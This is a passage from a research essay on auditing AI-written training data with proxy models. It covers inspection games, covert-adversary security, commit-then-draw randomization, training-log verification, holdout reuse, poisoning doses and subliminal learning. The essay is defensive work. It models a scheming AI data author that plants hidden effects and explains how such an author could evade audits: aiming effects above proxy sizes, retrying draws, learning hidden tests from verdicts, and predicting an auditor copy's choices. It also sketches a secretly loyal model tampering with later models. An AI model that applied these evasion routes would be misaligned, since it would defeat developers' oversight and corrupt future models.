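$$\frac{d + f\alpha}{b + d}.$$

Avenhaus shows that the inspector may have to announce its strategy credibly to get the inspectee to comply. Without a credible announcement, and with a fixed false-alarm rate, there can be an equilibrium in which the inspectee sometimes breaks the rules.

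When to use a limited number of inspections is a separate problem. von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, solved it for $m$ inspections over $n$ periods, assuming that an inspection always catches a violation in the same period. The penalty for a detected violation is $b$ times the reward for a successful one. With more periods than inspections remaining, the inspector should inspect in the current period with probability

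$$p = \frac{s(n-1,\,m-1)}{s(n,\,m)}, \qquad s(n,m) = \sum_{i=0}^{m} \binom{n}{i}\, b^{\,m-i}.$$

For one inspection, this simplifies to $p = 1/(n+b)$. Suppose a developer can run only one large audit across the next four datasets, and the penalty equals the reward, so $b = 1$. It should audit the first dataset with probability 1/5. As long as the audit remains unused, it should audit the second with probability 1/4, the third with probability 1/3, and the fourth with certainty.

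This schedule doesn't depend on how many violations have already succeeded or how valuable they were, which is useful because a developer wouldn't know either of these things. Von Stengel also shows that if the inspector can commit to the schedule in advance, the inspectee follows the rules as long as inspections remain. After the last inspection, nothing deters an inspectee that knows no more are coming.

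A developer that audits only some datasets can use larger proxies for the same average compute. The comparison of the two approaches below uses the invented model with $\sigma = 1$, except that the author now gains $d$ from a successful evasion and loses $b$ from detection. If the effect appears in neither the audit nor the full run, the author gains and loses nothing. The author chooses the aim that maximizes its expected gain. Both audits use 6.25% of the full run's compute on average.

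| Loss from detection ÷ gain from success | Evasion, 1/4-size proxy every time | Evasion, 1/2-size proxy a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 75% |
| 3 | 33% | 54% |
| 9 | 16% | 15% |
| 19 | 7% | 2% |

As its possible loss grows, the author aims for a larger critical size, farther above the proxy sizes. More of its attempts then fail because the critical size ends up above the full size. The occasional half-size proxy can expose attempts across a wider range of critical sizes, so the author must be more cautious once the possible loss is large enough.

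No finite loss would deter this author completely, even when detection is certain for every critical size within the proxies' reach. The author could always choose a critical size so large that the gains from rare successes outweighed the losses from even rarer detections. In Avenhaus's model, by contrast, every violation carries the same risk of detection, so a single threshold is enough to deter it. When the author can choose its own risk, an audit can reduce the harm without achieving full compliance.

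### Covert adversaries

Cryptographers have turned the idea of a cheat who fears exposure into a definition of security. Aumann and Lindell (2007), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, studied protocols that let several parties compute a result together without revealing their private inputs. Full protection against arbitrary cheating was expensive, so they asked only that cheating be risky. Their weakest version requires that

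$$P(\text{detection}) \ge \varepsilon\,\Delta - \mu,$$

where $\Delta$ measures how far an observer can tell the actual outcome from one in which a trusted party did the computation, and $\mu$ is negligibly small. The number $\varepsilon$ is the deterrence factor. The definition ties detection to successful cheating because an adversary that cheats in only 1% of cases can't face detection in more than 1%. It doesn't rule out that some cheating succeeds.

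Their protocol achieves this with a random check. One party sends two encrypted versions of the calculation. The other party picks one at random for the sender to open, checks it, and uses the unopened one. If one version is incorrect, the check finds it half the time, so $\varepsilon = 1/2$. Ten copies raise $\varepsilon$ to 9/10.

Here too, the check can reach everything that matters, because the recipient might open any copy. But a proxy is not a copy of the full run, so if an effect's critical size is above the largest proxy size, a proxy audit has $\varepsilon = 0$ no matter what it randomizes.

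Aumann and Lindell also require that honest parties almost never face a false accusation. Otherwise a cheater could blame every detection on a fault in the protocol. Behaviour tests fall far short of this requirement, since only about one flag in seven was correct in the earlier example. A developer should therefore penalize the author only for a hidden effect that an investigation has confirmed.

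Another of their points applies to behaviour tests. They considered defining a covert adversary as one whose messages nobody could tell apart from an honest party's, but rejected this because a detectable difference is of no use unless the honest parties have a test that finds it, and an adversary that knows the test in advance might evade it. Similarly, a hidden effect can produce a clear difference between a proxy and its control that none of the auditor's fixed tests measures.

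### Can a penalty deter an AI author?

These models assume the inspectee wants to avoid the penalty. A passenger dislikes paying a fine, but what an AI author would lose is less obvious. After a confirmed detection, the developer could discard the dataset, retrain the author or stop using it to write data. An author that wanted to influence many later models would lose future opportunities to do so, and one that wanted to keep its present dispositions might lose them in retraining. An author that the developer was about to replace would have little to lose.

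The gain might also be very large. Forethought describes a scenario in which a secretly loyal model tampers with the development of later models so that they share its loyalty. If one success could shape every later generation, $d$ might be many times larger than $b$. If $d$ were 19 times $b$, Avenhaus's condition would require a detection rate above 95%, which an audit could not reach if it can't cover the sizes just below the full model.

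The threat of public exposure doesn't obviously help deter an AI system from cheating. *Calling out Cheaters* (2012) extends covert security so that the honest parties can prove to outsiders that someone cheated. It argues that even a small deterrence factor is then enough, because people and companies fear humiliation and legal consequences. An AI system doesn't face these in the same way. The proof would embarrass its developer, who might then prefer not to publish it.

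Deterrence also works only if the author considers the penalty. An AI could reliably push data towards a hidden effect because of habits it acquired in training, and change its approach when a filter removes its text, without ever comparing the risk of detection with the reward. The audit would not deter such an author, but it would still be worth running because detection lets the developer remove the data before the full run.

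For deterrence to work, the author must know about the audit and believe it will happen. The developer can publish the odds of an audit and keep each draw secret until the data are final. It should also aim for more than the bare threshold for deterrence, because in Avenhaus's solution with an announced false-alarm rate, the inspectee complies at a point where breaking the rules would serve it equally well. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) takes a more cautious approach in a model with one auditor and many agents. It guarantees the auditor's result even in the worst equilibrium, where agents may not tell the truth.

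Setting the threshold requires an estimate of $b/d$. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, note that inspectors can often estimate such payoffs only very roughly or not at all, even for states and companies. They show that an inspector may still be able to choose a good schedule. In one of their examples, the inspector can make a single surprise visit at time 1, 2 or 3 before a thorough final inspection at time 4, and an inspectee who violates gains in proportion to the time until detection. If the inspector chooses the three times with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, the expected delay before detection is 11/6 whether the violation starts at time 0, 1 or 2. The inspectee is better off complying if $b/d$ exceeds 11/6, where $d$ is now the gain per unit of time, but the schedule is optimal for the inspector whether $b/d$ is above or below 11/6.

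The choice between a regular audit and an occasional larger one does depend on the ratio, as the table shows. If the author loses nothing when detected, the occasional audit lets through 24 percentage points more than the regular one. If the author loses 19 times what it would gain from success, the regular audit lets through about 5 points more than the occasional one. A developer that can't tell whether its author minds detection therefore risks less by running the regular audit every time.

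## Can the audit plan be kept from an author that knows the method?

The plan can largely be kept from the author if the auditor doesn't make it until the author can no longer change the data. A developer can publish exactly how it audits, and the author still won't know which learning rate, data order or behaviour tests the next audit will use, because the auditor hasn't randomly chosen them yet. This protects only the choices left to chance, so it doesn't help with effects that appear only in models larger than the largest proxy.

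### Secret methods, secret parameters and undrawn parameters

A method is secret if the author doesn't know how the audit works. A parameter is secret if the author knows the method but not the value the auditor has already chosen, such as a learning rate. A parameter is undrawn if the auditor will pick its value at random later, from a range the author may know.

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A method tends to leak because many people use it over many years, and it takes longer to replace than a key. An audit designer who follows this principle assumes that the author knows the whole method and asks what still protects the developer.

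A secret parameter passes this test only while it stays secret. The auditor can replace a leaked value, but only after noticing the leak, and in a company where AI systems write research code, the value may be in a file that the author can read. If the auditor instead draws the parameter after the data are fixed, it can't leak while the author is writing, and learning it later doesn't help the author with that dataset.

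### The order of steps

The protection depends on doing things in this order:

1. The auditor fixes the method, including the odds of every random choice and the rule that turns scores into a verdict.
2. The author delivers the finished dataset.
3. The developer publishes the dataset's cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the whole file. Changing one character gives an unrelated hash, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same one, so the hash commits the developer to the data without revealing them.
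4. At a time announced in advance, the auditor draws the parameters.
5. The auditor trains the proxies and applies the rule.
6. If the data pass, the developer starts the full run and checks that it uses the committed dataset.

Cryptographers use the same order to audit finished models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which the auditor first fixes what it will measure and which scores it will accept. The developer then commits to the model's weights, and the auditor chooses the test sequences only after that. If the developer knew the sequences earlier, it could fit the model to them, and a good score would mean little.

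The draw needs a source that neither the author nor the auditor controls. Dice or a hardware noise generator will do for people who can watch. A public randomness beacon, a service that publishes a new random value at fixed intervals, also lets outsiders check the draw later. If $h_D$ is the dataset's hash and $b$ is the first beacon value after the announced time, the auditor can compute a seed

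$$s = H(h_D \,\|\, b),$$

where $H$ is a hash function and $\|$ joins the two strings, and derive every parameter from $s$.

Without $b$, an author that knew the formula could hash its dataset and work out the audit's parameters before delivering anything. It could also compare the parameters for many slightly different versions of the data and deliver the one it preferred. If one draw in 20 suited it, it would need to try about 20 versions on average to find one.

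If the auditor chooses the pass mark after seeing the scores, it can excuse an inconvenient result. If it draws the parameters before the data is delivered, only secrecy keeps the author from knowing them. Without a hash, someone can alter the data unnoticed between the audit and the full run, perhaps innocently, by removing duplicates or changing the mixture. The hash should cover the final processed text and the share of each source. A list of web addresses is not enough, because the pages can change.

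If the author can withdraw a dataset after seeing the parameters and submit it again, it can keep trying until it gets a favourable draw. A dataset with a 20% chance of passing on any one draw has about a 67% chance of passing at least once in five. The auditor should count a withdrawal as a refusal, and the developer should not be able to order a second draw because it dislikes the first.

### Data written during the run

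The most serious omission is failing to audit data written mid-run. Developers don't always have all the data when training starts, and an AI author may supply more later. It writes this data after the draw, possibly knowing the result, and the published hash doesn't cover it. In the worst case, the audit approves all the earlier data and misses the harmful data added later. Forethought suggests that companies add such data only after tracking and vetting where it came from.

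An auditor can treat each later batch as a new delivery, with its own hash and draw. Auditing ten batches need not take ten times the compute, because the auditor can save its proxies and continue training them on each batch as it arrives. If every proxy keeps the same proportion to the full run, the total compute stays the same. But the full run has to wait for each verdict. The auditor also drew the saved proxies' sizes long before the author wrote the new batch, so it now has to keep those sizes secret. It can still draw a new data order and new tests for each batch, and occasionally start a new proxy from scratch.

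Reinforcement learning is harder because the model's own attempts at its tasks become training data, and nobody can hash them in advance. The developer can commit to the tasks and the grading code but not to the attempts, so approving the tasks gives weaker assurance than approving a fixed text.

### Checking that the full run used the audited data

Most research on verifying training data assumes the verifier is an outsider who distrusts the developer. In a proxy audit, the developer wants to know the truth and can give the auditor access to its data, weights and code. But an AI may have written the software that loads the data and keeps the logs, or may be able to edit it.

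A basic check is to hash every batch as it enters training and compare it with the committed dataset. Banerjee and Aarne recommend write-once storage, approval by several people for any change to a dataset, and periodic re-hashing. They also point out that a model in training has no stable hash to check against, because its weights keep changing. So a log of batches records what the loader reported, and the developer needs other evidence that those batches produced the weights.

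*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes an early method in which the developer gives a verifier the data, the code and a series of checkpoints, and derives the starting weights and data order from a hash of the dataset. Changing a single bit of the data would give an entirely different order, which makes it very hard to find another dataset that fits the same checkpoints. A seed that the developer can compute in advance is good enough for this purpose, because it stops anyone from designing the order. The method also lets the developer add a number of its own choice so that it can repeat an experiment with other seeds, but an audit shouldn't allow this.

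The verifier then looks for signs of recent memorization. Choi and colleagues found that a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters had its lowest loss on a segment of text, relative to fresh text, at the checkpoint just after it had trained on that segment. Tests on 1% of the data detected invented checkpoints and segments that the developer had partly skipped, and used about 1.3% of the training compute.

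The same tests can't find added text, because the verifier doesn't know what to look for. Retraining a segment and comparing the resulting weights can expose an addition, but the verifier has enough compute to do this for only a few segments. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition to a small number of segments would go undetected, and that the method can't yet detect inserted backdoors. This is a large gap for a proxy audit, because proxies also tend to miss small sources. The method doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, but it does extend to data that arrive in large batches, with a new seed for each batch.

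*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that is better at detecting added data. It records every training step in a signed chain, in which each entry depends on the one before. Each entry contains a hash of the batch and compact fingerprints of the model's state before and after the step. The system also replays a random 1% of steps to check that the recorded batch produces the recorded change. In tests, it almost always detected added, removed and substituted data at the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model.

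A simple calculation shows where the limit lies. If someone falsifies $k$ steps, and a replay always exposes a false one, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^k.$$

The chance of replaying at least one step of an insertion is 63% if it spans 100 steps and 95% if it spans 300, but only about 10% if it spans ten. A developer worried about short insertions would have to replay more steps.

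Liu and Sharma trained models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, and keeping the record lengthened the largest model's training by up to 19%. If the overhead stayed that high in a frontier run, checking the data would take more compute than training a proxy at 1/3 of full size. The practical version also relies on a disguised program that signs the record, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge or alter it. I would not expect that assumption to hold for long against an AI that is skilled at breaking into software and has access to the training machines.

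Other ways to secure the record also have problems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a separate tamper-resistant processor that could verify training data through hashes, and it lists checks based on logs and replays as still needing research and development. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme that replays intervals of training, has to allow for small differences between honest runs on different chips, so a change smaller than that allowance would pass the check.

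Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement about private data without revealing the data, would require less trust. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit in which the developer commits to a dataset and a model, proves that training on the dataset produced the model, and later answers auditors' questions. But proving every training step is slow. Liang and colleagues cite about 15 minutes per step for an image network called VGG-11. Their own protocol avoids this by proving only how a finished model scores, so it can't show which data the model trained on.

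### What repeated audits give away

Even if an audit is perfectly random, the data author can learn about it from the verdicts on many datasets. How much it can learn depends on what the auditor reuses. New draws of the learning rate and data order are independent of earlier ones, but good behaviour tests take work to write, so an auditor will be tempted to reuse the same hidden set.

Statisticians have studied this problem with holdout sets, which are data an analyst sets aside to check a result. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst who was not trying to cheat but used a holdout set of 10,000 examples twice, first to choose promising variables and then to test the classifier built from them. The labels were random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%, but the accuracy measured on the holdout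 set was above 63%.

They also proved a limit on how fast such damage can grow. Applied to an audit, suppose that any harmful dataset written in ignorance of the hidden tests would pass a random selection of them with probability at most $\beta$. If the author has since received $k$ bits of feedback about those tests, the probability that its next harmful dataset passes is at most

$$2^k \beta.$$

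The author can prepare at most $2^k$ different responses, one for each possible value of the $k$ bits, and each response passes with probability at most $\beta$.

With $\beta$ at one in a million, ten pass-or-fail verdicts raise the limit to about 0.1%. After 20, it exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The auditor can slow this down by retiring the tests after a set number of refusals. If it retires them after the second refusal, 20 verdicts can form only

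$$1 + 20 + 190 = 211$$

different histories, and the limit is about 0.02%.

Explaining refusals removes much of this protection. If each refusal comes with one of ten possible reasons, the number of histories rises to 19,201 and the limit to about 1.9%. With 100 possible reasons, the limit no longer guarantees anything. These are upper limits, and a real author may learn far less from its verdicts. But no proxy audit is likely to have a $\beta$ near one in a million. At $\beta = 20\%$, three verdicts make the limit useless, so an auditor should replace its hidden tests often instead of relying on the formula.

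Withholding the reason for a refusal harms honest authors, because they can't fix an accidental fault without knowing what it was. If hidden effects are rare, most refusals will fall on harmless data.

Dwork and colleagues offer a compromise in an algorithm called Thresholdout. An auditor could adapt it by giving the author a set of practice tests and keeping a similar set hidden. If the scores on the two sets roughly agree, the auditor only confirms the practice score. If they disagree, it reports the hidden score with random noise added. After a fixed number of disagreements, it stops answering. In the simulation with random labels, this prevented the false 63%, but the reported accuracies could be off by 4 percentage points. An honest author can find most faults with the practice tests. To explain the rest, the auditor can keep a separate set of tests that it is willing to reveal, and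 discard each one after revealing it.

The budget is necessary because noise alone doesn't stop a determined adversary. Dwork and colleagues cite proofs that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can give accurate answers indefinitely to an adversary that knows the distribution behind the hidden data. An AI that helped write the pool of tests would have roughly that knowledge.

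New draws also don't stop the author from learning about its own data. Each verdict gives evidence of what such data do to a model, and a refusal at a known proxy size shows that the effect appears at that size. The author could use this to aim its next dataset more precisely. But an AI system learns from past audits only if their results reach it through its instructions, its files or its training data. The developer controls those channels and can give the verdict and the reasons only to human staff.

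### When author and auditor are copies of one model

If a company uses one model both to write data and to assess trained models, the author may be a copy of the auditor. In that case, the author can often predict the audit plan without seeing it, by working out what plan it would choose as the auditor.

A random source outside the auditor model has to choose the training configuration. Suppose the model itself chooses among eight configurations and picks the same one 60% of the time. A copy that guesses that configuration is right 60% of the time, even if the auditor never writes its choice down. With a uniform random draw, the best guess is right 12.5% of the time, whatever the two models have in common. Asking the auditor model to choose "at random" doesn't solve the problem, because its answers may still favour some configurations, and a copy would favour the same ones.

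Random selection doesn't make up for a predictable or incomplete pool of tests. If one model writes all the behaviour tests, a copy of it acting as the data author may foresee most of them, and the pool will have no test for any kind of misconduct the model didn't think of. People and unrelated models should therefore write part of the pool. The auditor copy may also share the author's unwanted disposition and interpret a worrying result charitably, so the verdict should follow a fixed rule and someone else should investigate the flags.

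The author may also derive from the same base model as the model in training. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording which model generated each piece of synthetic data because of subliminal learning, in which a model can pick up a trait from another model's harmless-looking output, but only if both derive from the same base model. A small proxy derived from a different base model than the author might show nothing, so the auditor can use the record to identify when a clean result from such a proxy deserves less weight.

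### Should the method itself be secret?

Forethought's conditional case for secrecy in January 2026 covers data filters as well as audits. It suggests that companies could restrict who knows how a filter works if experiments show that attackers can beat it by iterating. Banerjee and Aarne already recommend keeping filters confidential and assigning different stages to separate teams so that no insider understands the whole pipeline. They concede that this lowers productivity, may make the filters worse and concentrates power in the few people who know the system.

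The main argument against secrecy is that outsiders cannot review a secret method. The people who design an audit may not easily see what they have overlooked. For example, they might run every proxy at one learning rate without realising that a slightly different rate can reverse the result. An outsider who knew the research could quickly point this out, while a hostile author that discovered it would have no reason to mention it.

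Kerckhoffs's principle supports the critics, but less strongly for audits than for ciphers. A modern cipher has too many possible keys to try them all, so publishing the method barely helps an attacker. An audit may have only a few dozen meaningfully different configurations, and an author might prepare for most of them. Hiding part of the method could then add real protection until that part leaks.

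Outside review is partly compatible with secrecy from the AI author, because a developer can let independent experts examine the whole design in confidence while keeping the documents away from its AI systems and out of their training data. Publishing the design on the open web makes this much harder, because later models may train on the text. I think the hidden test questions are worth keeping secret, since a test loses much of its value once the author has seen it. The overall design should still work after publication, because an author that works inside the company will probably learn it anyway.

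## What does a full-size model trained on part of the data reveal?

Training a full-size model on part of the data can reveal effects that appear only above the largest proxy size, a range that neither random draws nor secrecy could cover. However, the model trains on fewer relevant examples than it would in the full run, and some effects appear only after a minimum number. The result also depends on which full-size model the auditor starts from, because the same data can change one model a lot and another very little.

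### Starting from an existing model

An auditor learns little from training a full-size model from scratch on a small sample of the data. In the earlier example, the model has 100 billion parameters and the full run uses 2 trillion training tokens. With 1% of that run's compute, the auditor could train the model on 20 billion tokens, or one token for every five parameters, which would leave it too weak for most behaviour tests. The auditor would do better to start from a full-size checkpoint that is already capable and continue its training on 20 billion tokens of the data under audit.

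One way to do this is an annealing run, in which the auditor continues training the checkpoint on a mixture of familiar and new data while lowering the learning rate towards zero. Lowering the rate lets the model settle, so even a short run can give usable scores. The teams that built the open models Llama 3 and OLMo 2 used short annealing runs to judge data sources. An audit would add behaviour tests and a matched control run.

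Light fine-tuning takes even less compute. In a common form called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the auditor freezes the model's own weights and trains a small set of added ones. Very little data can be enough to change a model this way. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 6,575 datasets, each with about 150 examples, that alter a model's behaviour outside the subject of the data. For instance, after training on one set of everyday questions and answers, a model responded to criticism with repetitive apologies. Some effects did not recur when the researchers trained on the same dataset again, so an auditor should repeat even these small runs with several seeds.

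Both methods need a full-size checkpoint. If the AI wrote data for a later stage of training, such as instruction tuning, the developer already has the model that will be trained on them. If the data are for pretraining, the auditor can use an earlier model of the same size. The developer could also start the full run on trusted text alone and add the AI-written data only after a copy of an early checkpoint has passed the audit.

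How much of the AI's text fits into such a run depends on how much it wrote. If the AI wrote 0.5% of the data, or 10 billion tokens, all of its text fits into the 20-billion-token run and makes up half of the mixture. Training the full-size model on this mixture takes 1% of the full run's compute, or 2% with a control. If the AI wrote 20% of the data, or 400 billion tokens, the same run can cover at most a twentieth of its text.

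### The dose gap

The best evidence that the number of poisoned documents can matter more than their share of the training data is in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Souly and colleagues pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on datasets that grew with the model, and added 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to plant one behaviour. The behaviour did not appear with 100 documents, but with 250 it appeared at every model size, although those documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and only 0.00016% of the largest one's. They found the same dependence on number rather than share when they fine-tuned finished models.

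A small proxy can predict an effect like this if it sees the full dose. A 600-million-parameter model trained on all 250 documents would have correctly predicted the result for the 13-billion-parameter model, using about 470 times less compute. But an ordinary proxy trains on a proportional sample, and a tenth of the data would contain only about 25 of the documents. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, learning the biographies depended on their share of the data as well as the dose, perhaps because they take up far more capacity than one planted behaviour. Auditors don't know in advance which kind of effect to expect, so they need some runs that preserve the share and others that preserve the dose.

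Suppose that an effect needs 250 examples and the dataset holds 300. A random half contains about 150 of them, and the chance that it contains 250 is practically zero. The auditor could train one full-size model on each half, find nothing in either, and approve a dataset that produces the effect as a whole. (Nobody has measured the threshold this precisely. Souly and colleagues tested nothing between 100 and 250 documents in pretraining, so it is an assumption that 150 would be too few.)

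The table shows how large a random sample has to be for a 95% chance of including at least 250 relevant examples.

| Relevant examples in the dataset | Sample needed |
|---|---|
| 300 | 87% |
| 500 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 27% |
| 5,000 | 6% |

A small sample therefore works well for detecting effects whose examples make up much of the data, and badly for effects that the full dataset has barely enough examples to produce. The auditor can't tell from a clean result which case applies, because they don't know how many relevant examples there are. If the AI-written source is small enough, the safest choice is to include all of it, as in an enriched proxy.

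### Finding the harmful part

Once a run on the whole source has shown an effect, training on subsets can help locate its cause. The auditor divides the source in two, trains a model on each half, and keeps dividing whichever half still produces the effect. Narrowing 16 blocks down to one takes four rounds.

How the auditor divides the data matters a great deal. Assigning individual documents to the halves at random leaves each half with about half of the examples behind any effect. If the auditor instead keeps together all documents from one writing task or one week, the examples behind an effect that comes from a single task all stay in one half. When the relevant examples are spread evenly over all the tasks, no division helps, and both halves may look clean. Because the whole source has already shown the effect, two clean halves still suggest that the effect needs more examples than either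 half holds, or material from both.

An effect may need two parts of the data together, for example if one part introduces a fictional company and another describes how its staff behave. A random division into halves separates two such parts about half the time. Overlapping subsets avoid this. The auditor can divide the source into blocks A, B and C and train on A with B, A with C, and B with C. Any two documents then occur together in at least one run. More generally, with $g$ blocks and one block left out of each run, any $g-1$ documents occur together at least once. Each run contains a fraction

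$$\frac{g-1}{g}$$

of the dose, and the runs together use as much compute as $g-1$ passes over the whole source.

With three blocks, each run contains only about 200 of the 300 examples, too few to produce the effect in the example above. With seven blocks, each run contains about 257, but the seven runs together take six times as much compute as training on everything once. One run on the whole source is therefore better for detection alone. The overlapping runs are worthwhile when the auditor wants to know which block to remove, because the effect should disappear when an essential block is missing.

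Repetition can restore a reduced dose. If the auditor trains on a random half twice, the model sees about 150 relevant examples twice each, for 300 exposures. It is uncertain whether a repeated example has as much effect as a new one. The most encouraging evidence comes from *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), where a few hundred distinct texts, each used many times, passed on about 90% as much of a preference as 20,000 distinct texts did. But the student models in that paper learned from another model's full probabilities for every next token, which contain far more information than text alone. Training on half the source twice uses as much compute as training on the whole source once, so repetition too is more useful for locating an effect than for detecting it. The control run needs the same amount of repetition, because repeating any text many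 times can change a model.

Order is harder to preserve. If an effect depends on one part of the data coming before another, the auditor has to keep that order in every subset, and a run that starts from a finished checkpoint can't reproduce what the data would do to a model early in training. Such an annealing run can also exaggerate an effect, because it ends before the model has time to forget early material. In the *Hubble* experiments, a model did forget material it had seen early. Choosing the full run's data order at random after the author has finished would reduce the problem.

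### Why the starting weights matter

Unlike the examples so far, subliminal learning doesn't depend on content that someone could have recognized in the data. In the standard experiment, researchers give a "teacher" model a preference, such as a liking for cats, and have it write sequences of numbers. They remove anything that might refer to cats and train a "student" model on the rest. If the teacher and student started as copies of the same model, the student often comes to prefer cats too.

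A simplified calculation shows why a shared starting point helps. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights from which both models start and $\theta_0 + \Delta$ the teacher's weights after it has acquired the trait, with $\Delta$ small. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on the training text change with its weights. If the student learns to copy the teacher's outputs by reducing the squared difference, a training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes its weights by $\delta = \eta J^{T} J \Delta$. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

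$$\delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0,$$

so the step never leads away from the teacher's trait, whatever the text is about. A student with other starting weights has no such guarantee. With sampled numbers in place of the teacher's exact outputs, the argument holds only approximately.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism inside the models. A steering vector is a direction in a model's activations (the values it computes while processing text), and pushing the activations in that direction changes the model's behaviour. They found that an instruction to love cats affects the teacher much as a steering vector would, and that the student learns a similar vector. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer. Different models represent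 the same concept with different directions, which would explain why a student learns so little from a different kind of model.

The two studies differ on whether such a student learns anything. Tang and colleagues varied what teacher and student had in common, using small models from the Pythia and OLMo families. They counted a transfer only when a student was more likely to name the animal than every control was. The table gives the share of runs that passed this test and the typical gain in those runs.

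| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain among them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

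Transfer between different models is usually weak, with exceptions such as a gain of 44.8 points in one pair of different sizes. Even models that started from the same weights kept only a small part of the effect if they then saw their data in a different order.

Blank and colleagues found that none of three animal preferences transferred in either direction between a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and a Qwen model of the same size. They also trained Qwen students of four other sizes on numbers from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen teacher. Those students' preference for cats changed by −3.7 to +0.7 points, while a student with the same size and origin as the teacher gained 65.7 points.

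These results may be compatible. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of students with many different settings, and some of their strongest transfers came after so much training that the students' general use of language got worse. Only 14% of their runs between model families passed the test. If each of the six tests between OLMo and Qwen had a 14% chance of passing, all six would fail about 40% of the time. One study also used small models fresh from pretraining, while the other used larger models that had learned to follow instructions.

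Findings also differ on whether traits pass to the student when all of its weights are trained. In three models, Blank and colleagues found that traits transferred through low-rank adaptation, a light form of fine-tuning, but not when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did see transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model. An auditor who uses low-rank adaptation to save money could therefore see an effect that the real training would not produce, and nobody has shown that the audit can't also miss an effect that the real training would produce.

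Transfer differs even between checkpoints of one model. In the number experiments with Pythia, it was weak early in pretraining and later rose sharply. The checkpoint at 85,000 training steps was a poor student but a fairly good teacher, and its numbers affected later checkpoints more than the checkpoint itself. So a clean result from an early checkpoint is weak evidence about a later one.

### Which model to use for the audit

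The best audit model is the one that the data will train. For fine-tuning data, this is the exact checkpoint to be fine-tuned, trained with the planned method. A smaller relative is a poor substitute when the AI author may share a base model with that checkpoint, because the audit could measure a change of a point or two where the real model would shift by 35.

For pretraining data, drawing the starting weights after the data are final removes much of this problem, because the new model will not share the author's weights. The auditor can then use any capable full-size model with a similar architecture. If the developer is instead training an older model further, the starting weights already exist and the auditor should use them.

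Fine-tuning the author's own base model on the data may also be worthwhile, even if the developer never deploys the result. That model is the most likely to pick up faint traces of the author's dispositions, so it could be a sensitive detector. It would probably pick up harmless habits too, and a positive result would be better evidence about the author than about how the next model will behave.

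The choice of model seems to matter less when an effect comes from the meaning of the text. Ye and colleagues searched for their datasets using only a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, then trained five other Qwen and Llama models on them. Of the effects, 72% appeared in all five models, and 82% appeared in the largest, which had 14 billion parameters. Among the datasets whose effects AI readers had found hardest to predict, only 53% of effects appeared in all five. These results support using small proxies, but finding out how often a large model has an effect that a small one lacks requires full-size runs, because every effect in this collection had already appeared in a small model.

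### Forecasts without training

The auditor can pass the data through the full-size model and examine its activations instead of training it. Processing a token takes about a third as much compute as training on it. Processing the whole dataset would still take about a third of the full run's compute, but processing an AI-written source that makes up 0.5% of the dataset would take less than 0.2%.

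Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, average a model's activations over the training examples and add this average to its activations while it answers test questions:

$$\tilde{a} = a + \alpha\,\bar{h}.$$

Here $a$ is the model's normal activation, $\bar{h}$ is the average over the data, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The added average is meant to imitate the effect of training on the data. The test used four datasets that looked harmless but changed how often a model named a particular favourite. The table shows the rates for a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters.

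| Favourite | Before training | After training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

Two forecasts are close, the one for Reagan gets the direction right but misses almost the entire change, and the one for New York gets the direction wrong. The method took about 20% of the computing time of fine-tuning. Even these mixed results overstate how well it would work in an audit, because Wang, Xu and colleagues tried several values of $\alpha$ and reported the best result, which an auditor could not do before knowing the outcome. The auditor would also have to know which question to ask. In addition, each test dataset consisted entirely of examples from the biased set. If such examples made up only 0.5% of a mixture, their contribution to the average would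 be 200 times smaller, so an auditor should at least compute a separate average for each source.

Activations can also help auditors choose test questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured, before training, how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt in the model's activations. Closer prompts drew more harmful answers after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. This measure ranks prompts rather than datasets, so an auditor can't use it to judge whether a dataset is dangerous. But the result suggests adding behaviour tests that resemble the suspect data in both format and subject. When Li and colleagues changed only the format of the training data, from advice to computer code or the reverse, misbehaviour on the standard questions fell by an average of 52.5%.

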